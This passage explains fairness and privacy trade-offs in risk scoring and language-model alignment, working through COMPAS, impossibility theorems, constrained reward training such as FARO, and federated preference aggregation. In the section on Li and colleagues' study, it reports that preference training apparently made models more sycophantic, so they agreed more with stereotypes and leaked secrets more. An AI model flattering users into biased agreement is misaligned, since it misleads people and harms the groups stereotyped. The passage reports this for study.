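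The conflict became known through a dispute over COMPAS, the risk assessment tool used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, but a tool could not meet both standards of fairness because the recorded reoffending rates in the data from Broward County, Florida, differed: 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false-positive rates while keeping the ratings equally reliable would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Allowing even a small difference in reliability, however, makes many more combinations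 of error rates possible.

Chouldechova also calculates how a gap in error rates harms the people affected. Suppose a simple sentencing rule gives high-risk defendants one penalty and everyone else a lower one. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. Similarly, if a flag costs a benefits claimant a £400 payment and the false-positive rates are 20% for disabled claimants and 5% for others, disabled claimants with correct claims lose £80 each on average and the others lose £20. An appeals office that restored three-quarters of wrongly stopped payments would cut those losses to £20 and £5, reducing the difference from £60 to £15 without changing the false-positive rates.

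### The proof for scores, and its exceptions

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that giving caseworkers scores in place of flags does not remove the conflict. The proof concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, claims with errors have the same average score in both groups, and correct claims also have the same average score in both groups. The last two conditions are the equivalent, for scores, of equalised odds.

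Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of errors in it. For example, 100 claims with a score of 0.3 contain 30 errors, and their scores also sum to 30. Let x be the average score of correct claims and y the average score of claims with errors. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so:

disabled claimants: 500x + 500y = 500

other claimants: 800x + 200y = 200

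These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, whose only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every correct claim must therefore score 0 and every claim with an error must score 1, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for deciding which claims to check. Equal base rates and perfect prediction are the only exceptions to the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

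The version for flags has another exception, which follows from Chouldechova's formula. If a model never flags a correct claim, then v = 1 and its false-positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. It could still miss a fifth of the errors in each group. An agency might come close to this by flagging only claims with a plain contradiction in the paperwork.

In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett found less obvious exceptions where the outcome has more than two possible values. They also measured how far a model departs from calibration and from equalised odds, and mapped which combinations of the two departures are possible. If the claim data already contain everything that disability status could reveal about the chance of an error, a developer can gradually reduce one departure by increasing the other. The trade-off curve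 is convex, so a small loss of calibration can bring a relatively large improvement in equalised odds.

If the data lack some of that information, full calibration by group may be impossible. This can happen when a developer deletes disability status to try to make a model fair. Suppose two claims are identical in the remaining data, but the disabled claimant's claim has a 50 per cent chance of error and the other has a 20 per cent chance. The model has to give both the same score, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

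### Putting a fairness limit into training

Since exact equality is often impossible or expensive, developers usually set a tolerance. They choose the model's adjustable numbers, θ, to solve this problem:

minimise loss(θ) subject to gap(θ) ≤ τ

Loss measures the model's mistakes, gap is the difference between groups in some chosen rate, and τ is the largest gap allowed. The limit on the gap is a design constraint in mathematical form. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that demographic parity and equalised odds both fit a general version of it, as sets of linear conditions. A later method called FARO puts such limits on reward models, and *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) combines them with noise that protects privacy.

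The standard way to solve the problem is to move the constraint into the quantity being minimised:

loss(θ) + λ × (gap(θ) − τ)

The nonnegative number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At the solution, it equals the rate at which the loss increases as the limit τ is tightened.

We can calculate λ for the agency's example. Suppose the loss is the number of wrong decisions, the gap is the difference in false-positive rates, flags must stay 80 per cent right in both groups, and the model cannot catch more than 80 per cent of errors at that reliability. The agency can then narrow the gap only by dropping some of its flags on disabled claimants. If it picks them at random, the rest stay 80 per cent right. Lowering these claimants' false-positive rate by one point means dropping 25 flags, of which 5 were wrong and 20 were right. The agency makes 5 fewer false positives but misses 20 more errors, so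 λ is 15 additional wrong decisions per point.

| Limit on the gap (points) | Disabled claimants wrongly flagged | Disabled claimants' errors missed | Wrong decisions, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 280 |
| 10 | 75 | 200 | 355 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | 430 |
| 0 | 25 | 400 | 505 |

A limit of 20 points would change nothing, because the unconstrained model already meets it, so the multiplier would be zero. The optimality conditions in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) include this rule that the multiplier is zero when the solution does not reach the limit. A problem can also have many multipliers. *Set to Be Fair* (2025), which covers models that may return several possible labels, uses one for each combination of group and label.

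The net loss from tightening the limit depends on how the agency weighs different mistakes. If it counted a wrongful flag as three times as bad as a missed error, tightening the limit by a point would bring a gain of 15 and a loss of 20, so the net loss would fall from 15 to 5. A developer who reports "the cost of fairness" as a single number has already decided how to weigh these mistakes, perhaps without noticing.

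The example also shows why a penalty with a fixed weight is a poor substitute for a constraint. At a weight of 14 wrong decisions per point, the agency would leave the gap at 15 points, because removing each point would add more than 14 wrong decisions. At a weight of 16, it would remove the gap completely. No weight reliably produces a gap of five points. In many real problems, each further reduction in the gap adds more wrong decisions than the last, so some fixed weight would work, but the developer still has to find it. Developers commonly adjust the weight, λ, during training, raising it while the gap exceeds the limit and lowering it when the gap is below the limit.

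### What happens when developers pool preferences

Training on human preferences involves a similar conflict, between pleasing people on average and leaving room for a minority. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 30 per cent prefer answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

So far the minority has not disappeared, since anyone who knew the scores could recover the 70–30 split. The loss comes in the next step. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds of A against B become

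exp(0.85/0.1) = (7/3)^10 ≈ 4,784 to 1

(The last figure uses the unrounded gap.) The trained model gives answer A about 99.98 per cent of the time. Even if the starting model had chosen A only 1 per cent of the time, the trained model would choose it 98 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimisation has the same result in theory. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that its implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changes an answer's probability.

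With no drift penalty, the model would always give A. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They propose a different penalty that makes the model's answers match the raters' split, so it would give A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. They want this only for questions of opinion or taste, where no single answer is correct.

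Matching also has a drawback, because fewer users get the answer they prefer. If 1,000 users are divided in the same way as the raters, a model that always answers A gives 700 of them their preferred answer. A model that matches the split gives it to 70 per cent of the 700 and 30 per cent of the 300, or 580 people in all. The minority does much better, but the total falls by 120. A model that could ask users which kind of answer they wanted could satisfy nearly all of them, so the conflict comes partly from making one model treat everybody alike.

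The calculation also assumes that the 30 per cent are a distinct group of raters who consistently prefer B. If every rater were instead unsure and picked B three times in ten, the reward model would learn the same scores, but always answering A would lose much less. Developers would have to record who made each choice to tell the two cases apart.

### Limits on a single fairness requirement

The fairness theorems so far concern several requirements at once. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) looks for limits on a single requirement, that a group should have the same average cost as everyone else. The cost can be any non-negative quantity, such as an error or a delay. Than measures disparity by ε, everyone else's average cost divided by the group's, so ε = 1 means parity.

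Than's first theorem assumes that some cost is unavoidable: even the best possible decision rule has an average cost of m > 0 in the group. It also treats the group as something a rule can recognise from its inputs. Then every rule whose ratio is at most 1 satisfies

overall average cost ≥ ε × m

For ratios above 1, the right side is also multiplied by the share of the population outside the group. Suppose disabled claimants make up a fifth of all claimants, and the best possible model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of their claims and 2 per cent of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 3.6 per cent. Under the theorem, parity would raise that rate to at least 10 per cent, because the agency cannot reduce the disabled claimants' error rate and has to raise everyone else's to match. Limiting the gap to five points would raise the overall rate less, to 6 per cent.

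The proof is short. If every group has the same average loss, the overall average cannot be lower than the lowest average achievable for the group whose cases are hardest to judge. The trade-off therefore arises from one group's cases being harder to judge than the other's, not from uncertainty alone. If the best model made mistakes on 5 per cent of claims in both groups, parity would not increase the error rate. Than's summary that any rule is "either bad or unfair" is therefore too strong.

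Another theorem gives the same inequality for a limited family of models. If no model in the family can reduce the group's loss below some positive level, parity again requires an overall loss at least that high, however much data the developer collects. This limit is easier to overcome, because a richer model or better information about the group may lower that level.

The remaining theorem is about learning from a limited number of examples, with yes-or-no labels and a task for which a perfect rule exists. It considers the worst such task for each learning method. Than divides the people outside the group into at least twice as many types as there are training examples and gives each type a random label. The learner never sees at least half of the types and can only guess their labels, so on average it is wrong about at least a quarter of these people. Than derives from this that the expected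 disparity ratio is at least 1/4, and concludes that no learner can consistently avoid unequal performance.

That conclusion does not follow from the bound, because a ratio of 1, which is perfect parity, is well above 1/4. Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. The argument uses a minimum value, c, for the group's error rate so that the ratio does not become very large when errors are rare. It shows that the learner's worst-case error is at least c/4 multiplied by the share of people outside the group. But c is only part of the fairness measure and has no effect on what the learner does. The bound holds for every c up to 1, whether or not the learner is required to be fair. It is therefore the familiar result that no method learns every possible task well from limited data, and it does not show that fairness requires more data.

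Than acknowledges that the theorems don't cover systems whose decisions affect their future data, and that how severe the effects are in real applications is an open question.

### Whether the labels are right

All these calculations compare a model's output with a recorded label, such as "contained an error" or "reoffended". *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) argues that researchers who describe a trade-off between fairness and accuracy have usually assumed that the labels are right. Its main example is lending in the United States, where lenders refused loans to qualified Black applicants and recorded them as likely defaulters. A model that matches these records scores well on accuracy because it repeats the lenders' discrimination. Cooper and Abrams write that trading fairness against this kind of accuracy means trading it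 against unfairness, "which is tautological".

The benefits agency could have the same problem. Suppose each group of 1,000 really has 200 claims with errors, but past caseworkers wrongly recorded errors in another 300 disabled claimants' files. The recorded base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, as before. A model that reproduces the records flags 500 disabled claimants, 300 of them wrongly. A model that flags only the 200 real errors appears to miss 300 when judged against the records, so its measured accuracy for disabled claimants is 70 per cent, though its true accuracy is 100 per cent. The fairer model appears 30 points less accurate only because the records are wrong.

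Bad labels also make some fairness tests misleading. The first model perfectly satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity when measured against the records, because it agrees with every label. Demographic parity would at least signal a problem, since it compares how often each group is flagged without using the labels. It ignores who has made an error, which is a weakness when the records are good but useful when they are not.

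The impossibility theorems hold despite this criticism. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about where the labels come from, so their result applies separately to errors measured against the recorded labels and errors measured against the true outcomes. When the records show different base rates, no imperfect score can satisfy all three conditions as measured against those records. But if the true base rates are equal, correcting the labels may remove the conflict. Than's inequality also holds for whatever outcome is used to measure the loss of accuracy, though the unavoidable loss may partly reflect bad record-keeping. Concluding that a score which is "less accurate on this data" leads to "worse decisions" therefore requires separate evidence that the labels are sound.

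That evidence is weak for COMPAS. Chouldechova acknowledges that the data include only reoffending that came to official notice, and cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the gap between the recorded base rates could be larger or smaller than the true gap.

Cooper and Abrams also object to treating fairness as numerical equality, because making up for past discrimination may require treating groups differently. They criticise the popular approach of softening the trade-off by collecting more information about the disadvantaged group. This can improve both accuracy and fairness, but it increases surveillance of people whom the authorities often already watch closely. The agency could check its labels by having independent reviewers re-examine a random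 sample of claims from both groups. That would spread the intrusion more evenly, though the reviewers would still have to read people's medical files.

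## Experiments that build fairness into alignment training

Developers can also build fairness limits into a language model's training, but they first have to decide which stage to constrain. An early template was Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023. Their labellers judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a "cost model" on the harmlessness judgments. They then adjusted the language model to maximize its reward while keeping its average cost under a limit, which they enforced with a Lagrange multiplier.

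The labellers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. Zero therefore marked the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. But the limit applied to the average cost, so enough very safe answers could offset an unsafe one. The method also did not compare how the model treated different groups.

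Ordinary preference training doesn't ensure fairness by itself. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to seven billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. They tested each model before this training, after it had learned to imitate the preferred answers, and after reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

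The researchers measured bias by asking the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. Agreement rose from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent, mostly during the imitation stage. To test privacy, the researchers told a model a piece of personal information, asked it to keep the information secret, and then asked for it. Leaks increased by 12 per cent on average, mainly in the later stage. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by a quarter, and toxicity barely changed.

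The models improved only at recognising immoral actions. The share they missed fell from 56.8 per cent before training to 38.3 per cent after reinforcement learning and 40.3 per cent after DPO. This improvement may reflect a greater readiness to say "yes". The test asked whether each action was against human morality, and every action was, so "yes" was always correct. In the bias test, "yes" was always the biased answer, so the same tendency would have worsened the models' results. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more sycophantic, which would explain the bias result, but they do not apply this explanation to the ethics result. Including some harmless actions and some statements contradicting stereotypes would have helped to test whether it accounts for both.

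### Constraining the reward model

Later researchers put fairness requirements directly into preference training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduced the most developed attempt, a method for training reward models called FARO. FARO requires preference data with group labels, which many developers do not have. Choi and colleagues used PRISM, a public collection of comparisons that records raters' backgrounds. They distinguish protected attributes such as sex from an "unrestricted" attribute such as age, which is allowed to affect the result. For example, an educational chatbot might reasonably give different advice to a child and an adult, but not to a girl and a boy.

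The constraint concerns how well the reward model predicts each group's choices. For every pair of answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability p that the answer the rater preferred will beat the other one. FARO averages p within each group and requires that

|average p in group i − average p in the reference group| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. Comparing every group with a single reference group saves a lot of work. Nine groups need 8 comparisons this way, and comparing every pair would need 36. The saving loosens the constraint, because two groups that are each within two points of the reference group can be four points apart.

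FARO uses probabilities because training works by small adjustments. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.3 points below the other, and an adjustment narrows the difference to 0.1. The ranking is still wrong, so a count of correct rankings would not change. But the probability assigned to the correct ranking rises from 42.6 to 47.5 per cent, and the training algorithm can use that increase to keep adjusting in the right direction.

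The gap in probabilities can be smaller than the gap in correct rankings, although Choi and colleagues state that it never is. If p is 51 per cent for every pair in one group and 49 per cent for every pair in another, the probabilities differ by two points, but the reward model ranks every pair correctly for the first group and wrongly for the second.

Training alternates between the reward model and the multipliers:

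1. All multipliers start at zero, so the first round produces an ordinary reward model.
2. The algorithm measures each group's gap. If the tolerance is two points and a group is eight points away from the reference group, its multiplier rises in proportion to the six-point excess.
3. The algorithm trains the reward model again, adding the multiplier times the excess to its loss.
4. The multipliers rise or fall according to the new gaps, but never below zero or above a fixed cap.
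5. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm averages the parameters of all the reward models it has produced.

Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation shrinks with more rounds and more data. The data term depends on the smallest group, and a group with a quarter as many comparisons has twice the statistical error, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities, who probably need it most. The proof also assumes that the loss and the constraints are convex, which makes it safe to average the parameters, but neural networks do not meet that assumption.

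The three versions of FARO are named after familiar fairness definitions but differ from them in content. "Demographic parity" is the constraint above, which is closer to equal accuracy than to an equal rate of flags. "Equalized odds" compares groups separately for pairs the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly, whereas the usual definition separates cases by their true outcome. "Counterfactual fairness" means parity within each subgroup of the unrestricted attribute, such as between men and women in the same age band. In its usual causal sense, the term means that a particular person would have been treated the same had they belonged to another group, which cannot be determined from averages over subgroups.

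*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats fairness as an objective. Its method trains text classifiers, such as hate-speech detectors, and lets users choose the ratio between the fairness loss and the accuracy loss. This gives them finer control over the trade-off but doesn't limit the size of either loss. Losses of 0.1 and 0.2 satisfy a ratio of one to two, and so do losses of 0.3 and 0.6. FARO's tolerance would better suit a developer who has to meet a legal limit.

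### FARO's results

Choi and colleagues tested FARO on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model has to say which of the two is bad at the job. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version adds facts that settle the question. A positive bias score means the answers lean towards the stereotype, and a score of zero means they don't lean either way.

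These are the results for ambiguous questions with three small open models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba:

| Model | Original bias | Bias, parity version | Bias, equalised-odds version | Bias, subgroup version | Accuracy, original and parity version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 | 63.91, 63.20 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 | 42.14, 46.55 |
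| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 | 58.97, 59.18 |

The parity version more than halved Gemma's bias and lowered its accuracy by less than a point. In the other two models, it reduced bias by a fifth to a quarter and raised accuracy. Part of Phi's improvement comes from its higher accuracy, because the bias score for ambiguous questions shrinks when a model makes fewer mistakes. Gemma made slightly more mistakes, so its mistakes must have become less stereotyped.

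In a second test, Choi and colleagues used prompts that mention many kinds of people. They drew ten answers from each language model, had the reward model pick one, and calculated the ratio of the chosen answers' toxicity to that of answers taken directly from the model. For Gemma, the ratio was 0.712 with the baseline and 0.193 with the equalised-odds version. For Phi and Qwen, no version lowered the ratio by more than 0.09. The equalised-odds version had been the weakest of the three at reducing Gemma's bias on BBQ, so a developer who picked a version based on one test could easily pick the wrong one for another.

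Both tests use the original language model as the baseline, not a reward model trained on the same PRISM data without the constraint, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training or from letting a reward model choose the answers. An experiment on predicting employment from US census data did have a suitable baseline. There the parity version reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 to 0.7 points with no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that the constraint can work in an ordinary classifier.

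### From the reward model to the trained model

A reward model matters mainly for its effect on the language model it trains. Choi and colleagues prove that if developers train two language models from the same starting point with the same β, one using a FARO reward model and the other an ordinary one, the FARO-trained model will be at least as fair, apart from a small error.

Choi and colleagues' proof does not show that a smaller gap between groups in the reward model must lead to a smaller gap in the trained model, because the constraint applies to averages and reinforcement learning acts on each question separately. They infer this from the correct observation that when the difference between two answers' scores grows, so does the difference in how often the trained model gives them.

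Suppose training can produce only two reward models. The ordinary one gives the preferred answer a probability of 60 per cent on every question from group 1 and 70 per cent on every question from group 2. The constrained one also gives 60 per cent for group 1, but for group 2 it gives 90 per cent on half the questions and 30 per cent on the other half, an average of 60. Unconstrained training would select the ordinary model because it fits the preferences better. FARO, with a tolerance of five points, would have to select the constrained one.

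If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, reinforcement learning raises the odds to the tenth power. The trained models then give people their preferred answer this often:

| Reward model | Gap in reward model (points) | Group 1 (%) | Group 2 (%) | Gap in trained model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 98.3 | 99.98 | 1.7 |
| Constrained | 0 | 98.3 | 50.0 | 48.3 |

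The constrained reward model scores the wrong answer slightly higher on half of group 2's questions, and a model trained against it almost always gives the wrong answer to those questions. The reward model still meets the constraint because its good results on the other half offset these errors.

Choi and colleagues also prove that the trained model's gap can exceed the starting model's by at most √(2 × drift). This bound quickly becomes useless as drift increases. A drift of 0.02 allows the gap to grow by 20 percentage points, and a drift of 0.5 allows 100.

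Real reward models may rarely behave as badly as the one in the table, so it is mostly up to experiments to establish whether fairness carries over to the language model. The main results do not show whether it does, because both tests used the reward model to score or rerank answers, not to train a language model. Choi and colleagues did vary β for Gemma and found the best compromises between 0.03 and 0.1. A direct test of the theorem would train one language model on the FARO reward and another on an unconstrained reward from the same data, then compare how they treat each group.

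### Separating or reweighting preferences

FARO uses a single reward model for everyone. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue that the single model is the source of unfairness because the majority's preferences dominate it. Their alternative, preference-aware RLHF, clusters raters with similar preferences and trains a separate reward model for each cluster.

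The test used 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. Twenty preferred concise answers, twenty detailed ones and twenty a technical style. A clustering algorithm used the answers each rater had chosen, including their length, to recover the three groups, though imperfectly. The reward models were simple statistical classifiers.

| Group | One pooled reward model (%) | Separate reward models (%) |
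|---|---|---|
| "Minority" group 0 | 41.2 | 68.8 |
| "Majority" group 1 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| "Minority" group 2 | 40.3 | 73.1 |
| All raters | 46.9 | 67.9 |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets the majority dominate and that separation largely corrects this.

The experiment cannot support the claim about majorities because no group was a majority. Each group had 20 raters, and each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts, so the groups contributed nearly equal amounts of data. The group called the "majority" was the one the pooled model predicted best, and it became the worst-served group when the reward models were separate.

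The pooled model was also a poor baseline, because its accuracy of 46.9 per cent was indistinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. About a quarter of the comparisons, or roughly 240, were held back for testing, which gives a standard error of about three points. A model dominated by one group's taste should predict that group well, but this one managed only 56.2 per cent. It seems more likely that the three tastes cancelled out. If some raters want short answers and others want long ones, a reward model trained without information about who is asking can learn little from their choices.

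The 21-point gain in overall accuracy is too large to be luck. The narrower gap between groups could be due to chance, because each group's score is based on about 80 test comparisons and has a standard error of around five points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that separating conflicting tastes makes them easier to predict, but little evidence about fairness to minorities. A version with 40 raters in one group and 10 in each of the others would test the original claim better. Training a language model on the result, which Gopinadh and colleagues did not do, would also help.

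Separate reward models don't settle how to train a single language model that everyone has to share. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) addresses this problem in a federated setting, where each group keeps its preference data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups are countries in one dataset and American demographic groups in another. The language model predicts how people will respond to a survey question, each group's local software scores the prediction, and the server combines the scores into a single reward.

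The server could take the average score, which can neglect a group that the model serves badly. It could take the lowest score, which ignores every other group. APPA gives each group a weight that depends on its record:

weight of group g ∝ exp((1 − h) / 0.1)

Here h is a running average of the group's past scores, which lie between 0 and 1. If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27 and 73 per cent. The weights even out as the worse-served group catches up. When the groups' scores are nearly identical, the server goes back to a simple average.

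Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 per cent over averaging. That figure matches one result, in which Gemma-2-2B had to rank survey answers by their popularity in each country. The worst-served country scored 0.434 before any of this training. An initial round of imitation, using only the most common answer to each question, reduced the score to 0.329. Averaging then raised it to 0.359, and APPA raised it to 0.461. Most of APPA's advantage in this case therefore comes from recovering what the imitation round had lost, and the net gain over the original model is about 6 per cent.

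APPA's gains were smaller but more consistent when the models had to predict the percentage of people choosing each answer. In all three models tested, it gave the worst-served country a higher score than averaging or the lowest-score rule did. For Gemma, the scores were 0.843 with APPA, 0.812 with averaging and 0.808 with the lowest-score rule. The lowest-score rule may do worse because it picks the least satisfied country on each question separately, whereas the final comparison averages each country's scores over all questions.

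APPA did less well at ranking answers for American demographic groups. It scored higher than averaging for the worst-served group in all three models, but for Gemma the difference was only 0.315 to 0.309. Gemma had already reached 0.318 after the imitation stage alone. For the other two models, the lowest-score rule did slightly better than APPA.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, gives another reason for caution. It compared a first version of the adaptive rule with taking the average, lowest or highest score. When the researchers trained a model to rank answers using the same kind of score, the adaptive rule produced the best average across countries, 0.61 against 0.58 for averaging. But the worst-served country did slightly better with averaging, at 0.47 against 0.45. The researchers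 acknowledge that their survey data may be unusually easy to reconcile across groups.

In the 2026 experiments, many countries lacked answers to some questions, so Srewa and colleagues used another model to predict each group's answers and treated its predictions as the truth. The scores therefore measure agreement with those predictions, and only indirectly with people. If the predictions are wrong for a small group, APPA will train the language model towards the error, and the group's score will still look good.

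### Side effects on other groups

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) examined how correcting one known bias in a model affects its other biases. They used DPO to train three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender, half of them ambiguous, and then tested the models on questions about age, disability, race and other attributes.

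Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. But separating the ambiguous questions from the disambiguated ones revealed a problem with questions about physical appearance, such as a person's weight:

| Model | Ambiguous, before and after (%) | Disambiguated, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8, 77.8 | 47.3, 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6, 43.3 | 68.0, 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1, 85.7 | 66.9, 75.6 |

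Llama, for instance, gave about 113 fewer correct answers to the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability, although its accuracy on race rose by 11.6 points. Paraschou and colleagues call it bias spillover when reducing bias on one attribute increases it on another.

The pattern may have a fairly simple explanation. The training taught the models to name a person when the facts supported it and to say "unknown" otherwise. In questions about appearance, all three became much more likely to name a person but did not learn as well to recognise when the relevant facts were missing. That could happen even if what the models associate with, say, being overweight did not change.

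The results don't distinguish between these possibilities, because Paraschou and colleagues report accuracy but not BBQ's bias score. On ambiguous questions, a model that guesses, naming the thin person half the time and the fat person half the time, would have the same accuracy as a model that stereotypes by nearly always naming the fat person as lazy. The study also has no control model trained on the same format with questions unrelated to gender, so the decline might come from training on BBQ questions in general.

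The paper's tables contain some errors, including an impossible p-value of 1.611. However, the physical-appearance results are consistent with the overall totals and are in the same direction for models from three companies. Whatever caused the decline, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed it. FARO's results could also hide a decline, because they combine all of BBQ's categories into one score.

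### Forgetting as a source of performance cost

Fairness training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. The mathematical trade-offs between fairness and accuracy are one possible reason. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for another, which is that further training on any material can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier.

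The researchers studied BERT-base, an older language model from Google, and Llama-3.2-1B. To reduce gender stereotypes, they swapped gendered words in news articles, so that "he" became "she" in a sentence about a cardiologist, and trained the models on the result. For comparison, they trained other copies on the original articles and on articles containing no gendered words. They measured stereotyping with a standard test on which a score of 50 means no preference. They measured general forgetting by how badly a model predicted ordinary text, and usefulness by how accurately it judged whether a sentence was positive or negative.

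In BERT, training on the swapped articles brought the stereotype score to about 50 and kept it there. Training on articles without gendered words also brought it to 50, but more of this training pushed it towards the opposite stereotype. Even training on the original, stereotyped articles lowered it somewhat. Because forgetting alone can lower the score, a lower score is weak evidence that the fairness content of the training worked. FARO's results therefore need to be compared with those of a reward model that had the same amount of unconstrained training.

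The swapped and original articles caused about the same amount of forgetting and left the models about equally good at judging sentences. Articles without gendered words caused more forgetting and a larger drop in performance. If the fairness content had caused the loss, the swapped articles should have done more damage than the originals.

Liu and colleagues then tried two common remedies. Mixing in extra neutral text increased forgetting and reduced performance. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model, similar to the one in RLHF, made little difference at any of the three strengths they tested.

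These results suggest that much of the performance loss developers attribute to fairness may come from retraining. A better training method could reduce that loss, but no method can remove a loss that follows from unequal base rates. The evidence is mostly correlational, and it comes from one way of reducing stereotypes and one sentence-judging task. RLHF may have different effects, and it may also reduce stereotypes less. Llama-3.2-1B's score on the stereotype test fell only from 71.8 to 69.2 after Meta's own instruction training.

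### Small models and multiple-choice questions

The language models in these experiments had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the assistants most people use. Li and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models because earlier research found that size alone did not make models more trustworthy, but they did not test any. Small models are useful for finding out that something can go wrong and for running the controls that would explain why, but much less useful for predicting how large the effect will be in other models. The decline on questions about appearance ranged from 2.4 to 14.3 points even among three models of nearly the same size.

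Errors on multiple-choice questions are easy to count because each question has one correct answer, but most of what an assistant writes can't be marked that way. Suppose the benefits agency uses a language model to answer letters from claimants, and the model gives vaguer advice about appeals to people who mention a disability. BBQ would not detect this, because answering a letter doesn't require the model to choose between two people. The agency could test for this by sending the model pairs of letters that differ only in whether the writer mentions a disability, and having staff who cannot see the letters judge the replies.

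Some developers recognise that benchmark results do not justify every use. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, 2025) describes a reward model that scores the fairness of another model's reasoning. It lists high-stakes decisions as outside the reward model's intended use, and these would presumably include stopping somebody's benefits.

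## Experiments that add privacy protection to training

Li and colleagues' privacy test measured whether a model would repeat a secret from earlier in the same conversation. A separate risk is that a model can memorise its training data and reveal it to later users. Developers can limit this risk by adding random noise during training, but the noise usually makes the model less accurate and may harm some groups more than others.

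### What a trained model can reveal

The most obvious leak is text. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025), Du, Liu and Cao planted the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in the data they used to train two versions of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. About 92 of the 36,718 training samples were copies of it. The researchers then gave the model the start of the sentence and calculated how highly the true code ranked among 1,000 completions. They measured exposure as

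log₂(1000) − log₂(rank)

A code ranked first has an exposure of about 10, and one ranked 500th has an exposure of 1. When the researchers trained all of a model's parameters without privacy protection, the model could produce the whole code.

Preference data can also reveal a rater's views, for example when the rater chooses between two answers to a political question. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that the question and both answers are often public or written by a model, so the rater's choice is the only private part of the record.

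The researchers measured this leak by having an attacker guess which answer a rater had preferred. The attacker compared the probabilities that the trained and original models gave to each answer. Many guesses succeed because people tend to agree, so the researchers subtracted the attacker's improvement on pairs outside the training data from the improvement on pairs in it. After ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), the difference was 7.4 to 9.8 percentage points on three public datasets.

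### The guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible trained models. The procedure is differentially private if it always satisfies

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

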